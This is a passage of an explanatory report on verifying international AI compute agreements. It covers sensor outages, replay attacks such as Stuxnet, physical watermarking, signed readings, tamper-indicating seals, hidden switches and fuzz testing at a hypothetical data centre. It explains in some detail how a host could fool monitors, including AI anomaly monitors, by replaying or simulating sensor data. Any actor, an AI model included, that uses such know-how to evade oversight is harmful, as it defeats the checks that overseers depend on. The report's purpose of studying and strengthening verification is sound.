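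China's environment minister said in September 2026 that fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem (Xiong 2026, *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring*). Hiring outside firms has not necessarily helped. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye 2026) examines a reform that transferred monitoring stations from local governments to companies chosen by the central government. Local governments then began to give those companies other contracts. After they did, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, but satellite measurements did not change, according to slides for the paper. An inspectorate that used local contractors to maintain its sensors would face the same risk.

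### The cases nobody knows about

These cases are little help in estimating how often tampering succeeds, because successful tampering goes undetected. Ten known attempts could be all that were made, or a small fraction of them. The known methods, such as leaving yarn in a sampler, may also be unusually crude, since careful operators are harder to catch. Tolk and Zendel answered "I don't know" about past tampering, and the same answer applies to any poorly protected sensor.

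The pollution cases probably also make detection look easier than it would be under a treaty. In China, the national government was investigating local officials and private companies, and its police could search phones and arrest suspects. Under an AI agreement, the national government itself might be suspected of interfering with the sensors.

Statistical studies partly avoid the selection problem because they cover every monitor, not only those that led to a prosecution. But the satellite comparisons needed a second measurement of the same air, and inspectors would rarely have one for a chip's activity.

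### What one outage proves

Sensors also fail for innocent reasons. Suppose an inspectorate has 1,000 sensors, ten at each of 100 sites, and 2% of them fail innocently each year. Suppose also that states deliberately silence two sensors a year. The inspectorate then sees 22 outages, and the chance that any one of them is deliberate is

deliberate outages / all outages = 2 / (2 + 20) ≈ 9%

An inspectorate that accused the host after every outage would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

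The timing of an outage can change this considerably. Suppose that each site has one suspicious week a year, for instance because satellite images show an unexplained delivery. One in 52 innocent failures should fall in that week, or about 0.4 a year. If half of the deliberate outages also fall in that week, that adds one a year, and the chance that an outage in a suspicious week is deliberate is about 1/1.4, or 72%.

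Clustering also helps to identify deliberate outages, but only if sensors fail independently. Two of the ten sensors at a site would then fail by chance in the same week about once in 30 years across all 100 sites. If the two deliberate outages were at one site in one week, such a pair would almost certainly be deliberate. But sensors at one site may share a power supply, a network and software. Even one shared fault a year across all the sites would reduce the chance that such a pair was deliberate to about a half.

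| What the inspectorate sees | Deliberate cases a year | Innocent cases a year | Chance that it is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outage | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| One outage in the site's suspicious week | 1 | 0.4 | 72% |
| Two outages at one site in one week, with no shared faults | 1 | 0.03 | 97% |
| The same, with one shared fault a year | 1 | 1.03 | 49% |

The scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated the odds that five Russian stations would independently go quiet within days of one another, and Pollack describes the result as "extraordinarily unlikely". This makes coincidence an implausible explanation, but Russia blamed its network, and a network fault could affect several stations at once. The timing is better evidence against Russia's explanation, though not proof, because the nearest stations stopped just before the plume was due.

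Even when a sensor fails by accident, the host may have cheated during the gap in the data. Tolk and Zendel warn that a host with access to a sensor's data knows when the sensor has failed and might take advantage of the failure.

### Agreed steps, and the time they take

The two sides can deal with this uncertainty by agreeing in advance what happens after an anomaly. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical bug as a violation. But if a cheat can pass off any anomaly as a malfunction, deterrence weakens. The draft therefore recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms. It also recommends that the two sides agree on increasing levels of disclosure that must end in a finding of either error or malice.

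For a power meter that goes silent, the steps might be:

- within an hour, the host reports the fault and hands over the maintenance log
- within a day, the inspectorate compares the gap with data from the site's other instruments
- within three days, inspectors replace the meter and take the old one to their own laboratory
- if the cause is still unclear, the host discloses workload records for the period

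The main objection to these steps is that a cheat can use them to gain time. In the Karaj case, Iran agreed on 12 September 2021 to let inspectors service their equipment. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) says that the agency sent four letters about the workshop over the next two weeks, but Iran turned its inspectors away on 26 September. The two sides did not agree on new cameras until mid-December, about six months after the attack, and Business Recorder reported that the agreement did not address the missing footage. At the invented 100 MW site, all the chips together could complete the forbidden training run in 23 days, so they could complete seven such runs in six months.

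Short deadlines would help, and so would a limit on unobserved time. Three days without any data from the site would leave 3.6 million chip-hours unobserved, about 13% of the 28 million required for the forbidden run. An agreement could cap annual unobserved chip-hours and require the host to switch off the affected chips when it reached the cap. The inspectorate would then not have to prove why a sensor had failed. An honest host would sometimes lose computing time to a genuine fault, but that risk would also give it a reason to keep the sensors working. The cap would have to be well below 28 million chip-hours, because a cheat could use its whole allowance every year.

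A host can still refuse to follow the agreed steps, as North Korea did when the IAEA asked it to put the seals and cameras back. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles in nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. Agreed steps would at least make it easier to tell a refusal from a fault.

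## How does replaying recorded normal readings deceive a monitor, and how is it detected?

The interference described so far left gaps or odd readings. Replay need not leave either, because it uses real readings from the right instrument at the right site, recorded on an earlier day. In *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, Liu, Mo and Johansson point out that replayed data has exactly the same statistics as live data, and that an attacker can replay it without knowing how the system works. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025), a paper on nuclear reactors, notes that valid old data is harder to flag than invented data.

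Many monitors look for anomalies by prediction. The monitor predicts each reading from earlier readings and from the commands sent to the machinery, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get an error, z. For one sensor, it adds up the squares of the last T errors:

g = sum of z² / P

P is the normal variance of the errors, so each term averages 1 and g averages T. The monitor raises an alarm if g is well above T.

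This test can catch broken sensors and clumsy forgeries. But recorded readings also follow one another in the normal way, so their prediction errors are small too. The readings may jump when the recording starts, but in many systems the predictions soon adjust. Liu and colleagues show that the chance of an alarm then falls to the false-alarm rate, so the test is no better than guessing.

An AI monitor that has learned what normal data looks like has the same weakness. Plachinda and Reyes (2022) warn in *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams* that a state could hide misuse of a facility by altering the sensor data that machine learning sorts for the IAEA.

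### What Stuxnet showed the operators

In the best-known replay, malicious software called Stuxnet deceived the operators of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It was designed to damage the plant's centrifuges. Someone submitted an early version to a virus-scanning service in 2007, but nobody understood it until years later.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that this version sat between the plant's sensors and the program that controlled the valves. It usually passed the signals through unchanged. Before an attack, it recorded 21 seconds of readings, then played them in a loop while it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out. The pressure rose, but the control-room screens and automatic alarms received the recording of normal operation.

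*Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, reports that the software first waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days. The attack could then last around two hours, and its designers expected the pressure to reach five times the normal level. It is unclear whether the pressure ever got that high.

A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Langner found that this version did not replay recordings, though many accounts say it did. It suspended the normal control program, so any screen showing the speed would have displayed the last stored value. The speed is normally constant, so a frozen number looked right. Iran replaced about 1,000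 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes Stuxnet as a possible cause, though these centrifuges often broke anyway.

Langner thinks that staff could have heard the speed changes if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall. The software controlled what the screens displayed but not the sound of the centrifuges. A program that searched for repeated readings could also have detected the 21-second loop, which would have played more than 300 times over two hours. Noise in real sensor readings rarely repeats so exactly.

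Under an AI agreement, the operator would be the one replaying data, and the inspectorate would be the one viewing it. An operator with a year of recordings could replay a different day each time instead of looping 21 seconds, perhaps choosing a day with weather and user numbers similar to the current day's.

### Physical watermarking

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the commands that control a system. Engineers now call this *physical watermarking*. If u* is the command that the controller would normally send, it instead sends

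u = u* + Δu, with Δu drawn from N(0, Q)

N(0, Q) is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance Q (a matrix if there are several controls). Only the verifier knows the values of Δu. In a water tank, for instance, the pump might run slightly faster or slower than necessary from moment to moment, and the water level should respond. A recording contains responses only to earlier random signals.

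In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues compare the watermark to a *nonce*, a random number that one computer sends another to check that the reply is new.

The watermark makes g larger during a replay. The monitor predicts a response to today's signal, which the recording lacks, and the recording contains a response to an old signal, which the monitor does not expect. Each mismatch adds the same amount to the variance of the errors. For a single sensor, the average value of g is therefore

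- T for live data
- T(1 + 2q) for replayed data

where q is the variance that one watermark adds to the errors, divided by P. With several sensors, the general result for the increase is 2 tr(CᵀP⁻¹CU)T, where C describes how the sensors measure the system and U how strongly the watermark affects it.

Suppose q is 0.25, so the watermark's effect is half the size of the normal errors. The average of g then rises by 50% during a replay. If the errors are independent and the monitor allows a 1% false-alarm rate, it detects the replay about 74% of the time from 100 readings and about 96% of the time from 200. A weak watermark can therefore reveal a replay that lasts long enough.

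The cost is that the system no longer runs quite as well as it could. Engineers measure this with a cost J that penalises both straying from the target and using a lot of control effort. The watermark increases it by

ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q]

where V, B and S describe the price of control effort and how the system responds to it. Both ΔJ and the rise in g are proportional to Q, so doubling Q doubles the loss of performance as well as the signal. In one of their simulations of water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues used a watermark that increased the cost by 30%, which many operators would find too much.

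*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to cameras by adding small random movements, which serve as the watermark, to a simulated robot arm. A neural network predicts how a compressed version of the camera image should change in response, and the monitor compares this prediction with the image it receives. The watermark is weaker when the monitor detects few signs of tampering, so the robot moves less erratically at those times.

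### Opponents who can calculate the right response

Watermarking relies on the opponent being unable to see the random signal or work out its effects. *On the use of watermark-based schemes to detect cyber-physical attacks* (Rubio-Hernan, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro, 2017) found that opponents who inferred how the system behaves could often evade the original detector. Using several watermarks whose statistics changed over time caught some of these opponents, but worked less well against those who assumed a form for the system's equations and estimated their parameters.

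An attacker with a good enough model of the system can replace the recording with a live simulator that computes a plausible response to each command. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that an attacker who has learned the system perfectly can imitate it undetectably.

Detection therefore depends on who understands the system better. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a defender who learns from experience what results to expect from each action. Their method can guarantee detection without false alarms only if

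Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

Here Φ is the smallest discrepancy that the attacker's imperfect model produces, ε is an upper limit on the defender's error, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future results count. They call this condition an "information advantage". They also found that the time the defender needs to learn grows in proportion to the time the attacker has had.

This is discouraging for an inspectorate, because the host built the data centre and has run it for years. The inspectorate could learn about the site from its data, and Liu and colleagues describe a program that does this while designing its own watermark. But the program assumes that nobody attacks the system during the learning phase, and the inspectorate could not be sure of that.

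Weerakkody and colleagues suggest attaching an extra piece of equipment whose behaviour keeps changing according to a secret sequence. In their simulation, the monitor easily detected an attacker that knew the main system completely but had to guess the sequence, while an attacker that also knew the sequence stayed hidden. At a data centre, the inspectorate would have to keep the equipment and the sequence secure inside the host's building.

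### Testing sensors that the operator owns

Arms-control inspectors had a similar idea before Mo and Sinopoli. In the 1980s the IAEA wanted to use data from a Japanese nuclear research facility's own computer-controlled system for monitoring a doorway. Checking and protecting every component would have been too expensive. Rundquist and Watkins (1987), in *Authentication of an Operator-provided Containment and Surveillance (C&S) System*, describe several cheaper methods that the agency was considering. One was to trigger the operator's sensors at random times and see whether the system reported it. Rundquist and Watkins emphasise this method because it could test the whole system by itself, from the sensor to the final record.

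A random test of this kind reveals a replay if the test event is missing from the data. It works best when the inspectorate can trigger the sensor without the operator's help, because an operator that knows about the test can restore the live signal until the test is over.

### The radio fingerprint of a room

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built to check remotely that nobody has removed nuclear warheads from a store. The host knows about every test but should still be unable to fake the answer.

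One antenna sends radio waves into the room and another measures them after they bounce off the walls and contents, producing a "fingerprint" that changes if anything moves. A host could record this fingerprint and replay it later, so the researchers added 20 small motorised aluminium mirrors. Each arrangement of the mirrors produces a different fingerprint.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The inspector installs the equipment, measures the fingerprints for a large number of random mirror arrangements and keeps the list secret.
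2. The two sides seal the room and the inspector leaves.
3. From time to time the inspector sends the host one of the arrangements. The host has to set the mirrors and return the fingerprint within a short time.
4. The inspector compares the answer with the list, then deletes that entry so as not to use it again.

The inspector can also send arrangements that are not on the list. The inspector cannot check the answers to these, but the host does not know which answers can be checked.

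The researchers tested the system in a steel container, 6 metres long and just over 2 metres wide and high, with empty steel drums in place of warheads. The fingerprints stayed recognisable for four weeks. Moving a drum by about 1 millimetre caused a detectable change, and moving it 7.5 millimetres had as large an effect as removing it.

A host might try to measure every fingerprint in advance. Each mirror has 200 positions, but only about eight are reliably distinguishable, because the mirror has to turn by about 44° before the change can be reliably detected. Twenty mirrors therefore have at least 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, distinguishable arrangements. Measuring them all at 0.4 seconds each would take about 15 billion years. Simulating the radio waves precisely would also have been far too slow, because the calculation was about 1,000 times larger than the largest that supercomputers could do.

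Machine learning was a more serious threat. The researchers trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million measurements to predict the fingerprints. With 16 to 20 mirrors, the predictions were not good enough to fool the inspector, but they kept improving with more data. By extrapolation, breaking the system with 20 mirrors would take about 11 million measurements, or eight weeks of continuous measuring. With 16 mirrors it would take two weeks.

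An inspector who wanted to rely on the system for years would therefore need more mirrors or slower measurements. A host that could measure only when the inspector asked, say once a minute, would need about 21 years to collect 11 million fingerprints. Tobisch and colleagues assume that better neural networks would reduce the data needed only by a constant factor. This is plausible but untested, and machine learning has advanced a lot since their experiment.

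They mention data centres as a possible use. The method might suit a locked store of switched-off chips, but in a working hall technicians move about and replace equipment, and each change would alter the fingerprint. The method also could not show what the chips were computing.

### Requests at the 100 MW site

Suppose the invented site is hiding its training run by replaying power readings from a week when all the chips were serving users. The inspectorate could send each sensor a fresh random number and require it to include that number in a digitally signed reading. If the inspectorate sends the number at 14:00:00 and receives the signed reading at 14:00:02, the sensor must have signed it within those two seconds. The host could not have recorded the signed reading during the earlier week, because the number had not been generated yet.

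Like other data authentication, this does not prove that the sensor was measuring the real process. If the host replays last week's electrical signal into the sensor, the sensor will measure it and sign the result with today's number.

The inspectorate could therefore also ask for a physical change, such as reducing one hall's load by 5 MW for two minutes, which means idling about 2,500 chips. Ten such requests a day would reduce the site's computing time by about 0.07%, which should be acceptable.

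Unlike a watermark, however, the request cannot be secret, because the host has to carry it out. The host could respond by switching the sensors back to live data. Because live data would show training, the host would also have to pause the hidden run and use those chips to serve users before the deadline. It would have to switch from the recording to live readings without a visible jump. If the requests were frequent and unpredictable, this would be a considerable nuisance for the host.

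A more capable host would keep playing the recording but subtract 5 MW from it for two minutes. This needs only simple arithmetic, whereas calculating a radio fingerprint needs an enormous simulation. The inspectorate can make the task harder by checking several sensors at once, since the chips' temperature, the network traffic and the cooling water should each respond differently. But a capable host could probably simulate all of these too. Load changes are thus good evidence against simple playback but weak evidence against a live simulator, unless there is at least one responding sensor that the host cannot tamper with.

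### Slow responses and reluctant operators

Some physical processes respond too slowly for a brief test. If cooling water responds as simple heating systems commonly do, the fraction of the full change visible after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is its characteristic response time. With τ at 20 minutes, a two-minute request produces only about 10% of the full change, so a 5 MW reduction looks like 0.5 MW. Inspectors would need to make a longer request or average the results of many short ones. A slow response also gives the host more time to compute a false response.

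Operators may refuse any disturbance, because a data centre has promised its customers reliable service and the operator of a nuclear plant has to consider safety. One compromise is to add a watermark only some of the time, which disturbs the system less but leaves periods without protection. Another is to use existing variation, such as the fluctuations in mains frequency that help to date a recording.

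Liu and colleagues also describe a method that does not disturb the process. A filter at the sensor alters the readings according to secret settings, and a matching filter at the receiving end restores them. After the settings change, the receiving filter no longer restores old recordings correctly. The method protects readings on their way from the sensor, but as with the fresh random number, a host could still feed the sensor a false signal.

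If an agreement relies on load changes, it should fix their maximum size and number in advance. It could also let the host postpone a few each month to protect an important job, but postponements need a limit because a host that could refuse at any time could replay recordings for as long as it needed.

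## What do authentication and tamper-indicating seals guarantee?

Authentication protects only part of a reading's path to the inspectorate, because a host can feed a false signal into an authentic sensor. Suppose the inspectorate has put a power sensor in each of ten halls at the invented 100 MW site. At 14:00, the sensor in one hall measures 10 MW. The current in the hall's supply cable produces a weak electrical signal in the sensor. A circuit turns the signal into a number, and a processor adds the time and a digital signature. The host's network carries the message to the inspectorate, where the AI monitor reads it.

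Baldwin (2016), in *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12*, considered what an inspectorate would need in order to trust a measurement like this. The report, from Sandia, concerns instruments that would measure used nuclear fuel before burial, with no inspector present. It has five requirements:

1. Nobody can interfere with the instrument without leaving evidence.
2. The instrument signs all data before the data leaves it.
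3. If outside information affects the result, such as a signal to start measuring, the instrument may need to check a signature on that too.
4. The inspectorate controls or independently verifies the conditions of the measurement.
5. Independent experts try to defeat the whole system before anyone relies on it.

None of the prototype instruments that Baldwin considered met any of the five. The table applies the requirements to the 14:00 reading.

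| Step | Main protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current flows through the cable | Inspection of the wiring, and other measurements of the hall | The host powers some chips through a different cable |
| The signal travels from the sensor to the circuit | Tamper-indicating enclosure | The host gets in, and inspectors overlook the evidence |
| The processor signs the number | The same enclosure, and a secret key | The instrument has contained a hidden fault since it was built |
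| The host's network carries the message | The signature | The host blocks or delays the message |
| The AI monitor reads the message | The inspectorate's own security | Someone breaks into the inspectorate's systems |

### Signatures and the custody of keys

To sign a reading, the instrument uses a published mathematical method to combine it with a secret key, then attaches the result, called a signature, to the reading. Anyone can still see the reading unless the instrument also encrypts it. If a single bit of the reading or the signature changes, the signature check fails.

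Baldwin recommends using a pair of keys. The only copy of the signing key is inside the instrument, and the matching public key can check signatures but not create them. The older method uses a single key for both signing and checking, so anyone able to check a reading could also forge one. Under a treaty, a state accused of cheating could then claim that the inspectorate had invented the evidence.

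The instrument should generate the key pair itself, so that even the inspectorate never sees the signing key. The inspectorate has to obtain the public key in a way it trusts, for instance by having an inspector collect it when the instrument is first switched on. Otherwise the host could supply its own public key and sign any data it chose. Each message also needs a counter or timestamp, or the host could resend an old signed message.

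Once the instrument has signed a reading, the reading can travel through equipment that the inspectorate does not trust. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, mention at least one site where signed data crosses the host country's network and sits on the host's computers. Every cable that carries unsigned readings needs physical protection. The designers of one facility put the sensors far from the electronics and left the cables between them unprotected. Several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit with sealed junction boxes had to be added later, and inspectors had to check all the seals. Signing the data close to the sensor would have avoided much of this work.

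That may not be possible for every instrument. Baldwin's instruments had a detector under water, connected by a cable to electronics outside the pool. Idaho National Laboratory calls tampering between the detector and the electronics a long-standing challenge for the IAEA, and has studied whether changes in the electrical noise on the line could reveal it.

Authentication also protects an honest host. Tolk and colleagues point out that an error or third-party interference in unauthenticated data could put a lawful operator under suspicion.

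### Why a broken enclosure spoils earlier data

A signature shows that someone used the signing key. It doesn't show that the instrument made the reading unless the key has stayed inside the instrument, and inspectors rely on the enclosure to keep it there. If they find signs of a breach, Baldwin says, they have to assume that the host has the key. They then can't trust anything the instrument has sent since they last found the enclosure intact, even if every signature is correct, because the host could have opened the enclosure right after that check and signed invented readings ever since.

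The inspectorate may therefore receive a reading within seconds but be unable to rely on it fully for months. Inspectors can follow up an alarm from the AI monitor at once, but a result showing nothing wrong remains provisional until someone has looked at the enclosure.

Suppose inspectors check the enclosures at the 100 MW site every 90 days. If the site had only one power sensor, a breach could spoil the readings for 108 million chip-hours, almost four times what the forbidden training run needs. With a separate sensor and key for each of the ten halls, a breach of one would affect at most 10.8 million chip-hours, too few for the run. The inspectorate could instead keep a single sensor and check it at least every 23 days.

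An instrument can reduce the loss by detecting a breach itself. Designers commonly keep the signing key in memory that needs constant power, and the instrument erases the key when it senses an intrusion. It can then no longer produce valid signatures, so the inspectorate knows roughly when the intrusion happened. Tolk and colleagues thought that with good enough detection of this kind, inspectors might need to examine the enclosure only after an anomaly. Inspectors would then be relying on the instrument to report its own breach. Baldwin, writing eight years later, was more cautious because most such detection covers only some kinds of tampering.

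### The main kinds of seal

A seal shows whether anyone has opened an enclosure's door or lid. Inspectors have to check the container, the wire or cable that passes through its fastening, and the seal that joins the ends of that wire or cable. Even a perfect seal can't show that someone has cut through the back of the container and repaired it, so the IAEA also has a laser scanner that maps the small dents and pits on a container's surface and compares them with an earlier map.

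Each seal also needs an identity that nobody can copy, or the host could break it and fit a replica. In most designs, this identity comes from random variations in manufacturing. The table draws mainly on the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011).

| Seal | What identifies it | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Random scratches and solder marks inside the cap | They remove it and send it to headquarters, where staff compare it with earlier images |
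| Fibre-optic loop | The random arrangement of fibre ends, and reflective particles in the seal body | They shine light through the loop on site and compare the pattern with a reference image |
| Ultrasonic bolt | Metal discs in a random arrangement, with a part that breaks on removal | They send ultrasound through the bolt and compare the echoes with a stored record |
| Electronic loop | Secret cryptographic keys | They read its log of openings and closings, on site or remotely |

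The metal cap is cheap and simple, and the IAEA has used versions of it for over 50 years (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021, *The Process of Developing a New Passive Seal for Safeguards Use*). Its main drawback is that inspectors learn whether someone tampered with it only after it has returned to headquarters. The electronic seal sends pulses of light around the loop about eight times a second, so it can record when someone opened a door. This would be particularly useful in a data centre, where technicians need regular access to equipment, because inspectors could compare each opening with the maintenance schedule.

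The IAEA is gradually replacing its metal cap seal with the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, which inspectors can check on site. The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and has a unique etched pattern, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA is also replacing its electronic seal. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the new model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four states. For some stores, the agency now uses a laser curtain that detects anyone entering the area, so inspectors don't have to seal every container. The same approach might suit a store of switched-off chips.

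Seal designs have to change partly because the longer one stays in service, the longer someone who has found a weakness can use it, as White, Parada and colleagues (2024) note in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*. Their own prototype contains coloured beads that turn black when air gets in, so that an inspector can see a breach at a glance. But of 83 prototypes, one turned black without any tampering and four more did so when the researchers threaded the wire through. Seals with openings for the wire also darkened by themselves, and after three or four months some were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for broken ones, which under a treaty could have led to an accusation of tampering.

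### How well seals resist attack

The best-known public tests of seals come from Roger Johnston's vulnerability assessment team, which worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne. The team examined more than 200 kinds of seal, most of them commercial but some used for nuclear safeguards. It reported that it could defeat all of them, usually quickly and with readily available tools. It also found that inspectors could often have caught the attacks if they had known what to look for, and that many seals needed only modest improvements.

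These results are a strong reason not to treat an intact seal as proof that nobody has opened a container, but they are weaker evidence of how the IAEA's newest seals would perform. White and colleagues say that commercial seals do not meet the agency's requirements, especially the rule that nobody can copy the seal or remove and replace the wire undetected. The agency also has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises. In addition, someone attacking a seal in a laboratory does not have to avoid a camera or finish before an inspector arrives.

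However, outsiders cannot judge how much the agency's precautions help. Baldwin explains that the results of such assessments are usually confidential, and that sometimes even the instrument's developer does not see them. This secrecy is reasonable, since publishing weaknesses would help a cheat, but it means that the public evidence is mostly about seals that failed. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) assume that a host state could get past most existing seals, locks and passwords without detection.

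An assessment is useful only if the assessors are independent and the equipment doesn't change afterwards. Haddal, DeLand and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* that when one member state's support programme develops an instrument, the IAEA has it reviewed through another state's programme. Any later modification requires a new review. They also warn that authorisation can take several years, during which attackers' methods improve. This delay would be a serious problem for AI agreements, because data centres replace their chips much more often than nuclear plants replace their reactors.

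When assessors find a weakness, the inspectorate can reject the instrument, ask for a new design, change its procedures to compensate, or accept the risk that some tampering will succeed.

### Who should build the device

So far we have assumed that the inspectorate owns the instrument. A host may not accept this if the instrument would be close to secrets, which in a data centre might be a company's models or its customers' data, because the instrument could record more than the agreement allows and pass it on. If the host builds the instrument instead, it could contain a *hidden switch*, a concealed feature that makes it give a false result when the host wants one.

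The United States and Russia faced this problem when they discussed how to measure plutonium from dismantled weapons. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, thought the host would most likely supply the equipment. An *information barrier* would keep the detailed measurements from the inspectors, who would see only a green or a red light. This protects the host's secrets, but it also hides most of the data inspectors could have used to notice that something was wrong.

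Inspectors can test the detector by putting a known radioactive source in front of it and seeing whether the right light comes on, but this shows only that the device works during the test. A device with a hidden switch would also pass, as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests.

If the inspectorate builds the equipment, the host will want to check that it can't be used for spying, and each examination gives the host an opportunity to tamper with it. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors had to send their radiation detectors 30 days before an inspection, according to Vavrek and colleagues. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling the detectors, with inspectors present, and it stored them between inspections.

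### Joint inspection and random selection

Kouzes and Fuller recommend designing the device to be as simple as possible, with complete documentation and parts laid out in plain view. An old processor may be better than a new one because it has fewer functions to explain. Both sides then inspect the device together. They compare photographs of the circuit boards with the drawings, and they rebuild the software from its source code to confirm that it matches what is installed. For a widely sold program, inspectors can buy another copy anonymously and compare the two.

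Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool for authentication. The two sides obtain several identical copies of the equipment. The inspectors choose one at random for use and take others home, where they can dismantle them in private. The host does not know in advance which copies the inspectors will choose.

Suppose there are ten copies, the host has tampered with k of them, and the inspectors take m home. The host succeeds only if the copy in use is a tampered one and all the copies taken home are clean:

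chance of success = (k/10) × (chance that m copies drawn from the other nine are all clean)

If the inspectors take one copy home, the host does best by tampering with five. It then succeeds 28% of the time, but the inspectors catch it 50% of the time. If they take three home, the host does best by tampering with two, which succeeds 13% of the time and is caught 53% of the time. A government that feared being caught would probably not accept those odds.

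The calculation assumes that a private examination always finds the tampering. If the host supplied all ten copies and concealed the same switch in each, random selection would help only if the examiners could find the switch. Kouzes and Fuller also note that the inspectors never have private access to the chosen copy just before a secret measurement. Random selection is also expensive because each inspection uses up copies. That might be acceptable for a small power sensor, but few operators would give up a rack of AI chips for a foreign laboratory to dismantle.

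### Testing a device with odd inputs

*Differential fuzz testing* is a way to check a device for tampering without taking it apart. In software, "fuzz" means random inputs, including ones a normal user would never enter. Vavrek and colleagues applied the idea to a radiation detector. Before handing the detector over, the inspector runs it through a secret random sequence of settings and records the results. When it comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the results. If a hidden switch depends on a certain time or setting, some of the random inputs may trigger it.

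Radioactive decay is random, so two results will differ even if nobody has touched the detector. The researchers therefore sorted the detected gamma rays by energy into J = 1,024 channels and calculated

D = (1/J) × sum of (a − b)² / (a + b)

where a and b are the counts in the same channel before and after. Chance alone makes (a − b)² about as large as a + b, so D should be near 1 for an untouched detector and higher for an altered one.

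The researchers ran 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, with a caesium source. In one trial, altered software added 10% to the counts, but only during one hour of the day. The test varied the detector's clock over three hours, and 38 of the 100 results went above the alarm level of 2, compared with none for the untouched detector. In another trial, the software adjusted the counts whenever the total was not what the cheat wanted, and 70 of the 100 results went above the alarm level. The researchers had raised that level to 4 because the detector's response had drifted more. One result from the untouched detector was also too high, probably because the detector had just started up.

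The trials show that the method can work, but not how often it would raise false alarms in the field. The researchers took both sets of measurements in one place within a few hours, and temperature alone can change this type of detector's readings. The test also used caesium, which would not have triggered a switch that responded only to plutonium. Inspectors would need to bring uranium and plutonium sources to trigger it.

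The original test also needs results from before the host had the detector, so an inspector who later thinks of a new test has no earlier results to compare against. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) tried using a second detector that had never left the inspector's laboratory. It compared three detectors, at least one about 40 years old, from two manufacturers.

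Normal differences between detectors pushed D to between about 3 and 15 without any tampering, so a fixed alarm level no longer worked. But when the researchers plotted D against one of the settings, the untampered results lay along a curve and the tampered ones were clearly above it. They judged this by eye and had no automatic rule for raising an alarm. Their altered software also duplicated half of the counts, a much larger change than the 10% in the earlier trial. They have not shown the smallest change the comparison can detect.

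Inspectors at a data centre might use the same method on power sensors, by sending an identical sequence of unusual currents through an installed sensor and a trusted one. There seems to be no published trial of this.

### Genuine readings of a staged scene

Suppose all of these protections work, and the 14:00 message comes from an untouched sensor that correctly measured 10 MW. The hall may still be using 12 MW if the host has run a second cable to some of the chips. Baldwin gives the nuclear example of instruments that shine neutrons from a californium source onto the fuel and measure the response. If someone replaces the source with a stronger or weaker one, the instrument will still measure the response accurately and sign the data correctly, but the conclusion about the fuel will be wrong.

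A more elaborate deception would replace the object itself with a hoax. *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures* (Fichtlscherer and Kütt, 2024) examines whether a hoax object could emit the same gamma rays as a real warhead, which it describes as an open question.

To guard against such deceptions, Baldwin advises listing every assumption behind a measurement and finding an independent way to confirm each one. For the power sensor, the assumptions would include the cable being the hall's only supply and the sensor still being around it. Inspectors could trace the wiring, seal the distribution cabinets and compare the reading with the heat in the cooling water. Random challenges can also help if the host cannot fake the response.

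Vavrek and colleagues present their test as one tool among many for making cheating too difficult or expensive. The proposals for AI agreements by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues also combine several safeguards. Seals and signatures would be used alongside guards, cameras and visits.

Layered safeguards can make cheating harder. Kouzes and Fuller observe that to open a sealed enclosure in view of a camera, the host has to defeat both the seal and the camera at the same moment. If the host had an 80% chance of defeating each, it would have a 64% chance of defeating both, and a 33% chance of defeating five such layers. But these figures hold only if the layers fail independently. If one local contractor maintains both the seal and the camera, or both send their data through a processor with the same hidden fault, the host may be able to defeat both by exploiting that one weakness.

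## How would a data centre be prevented from rewriting its own workload records?

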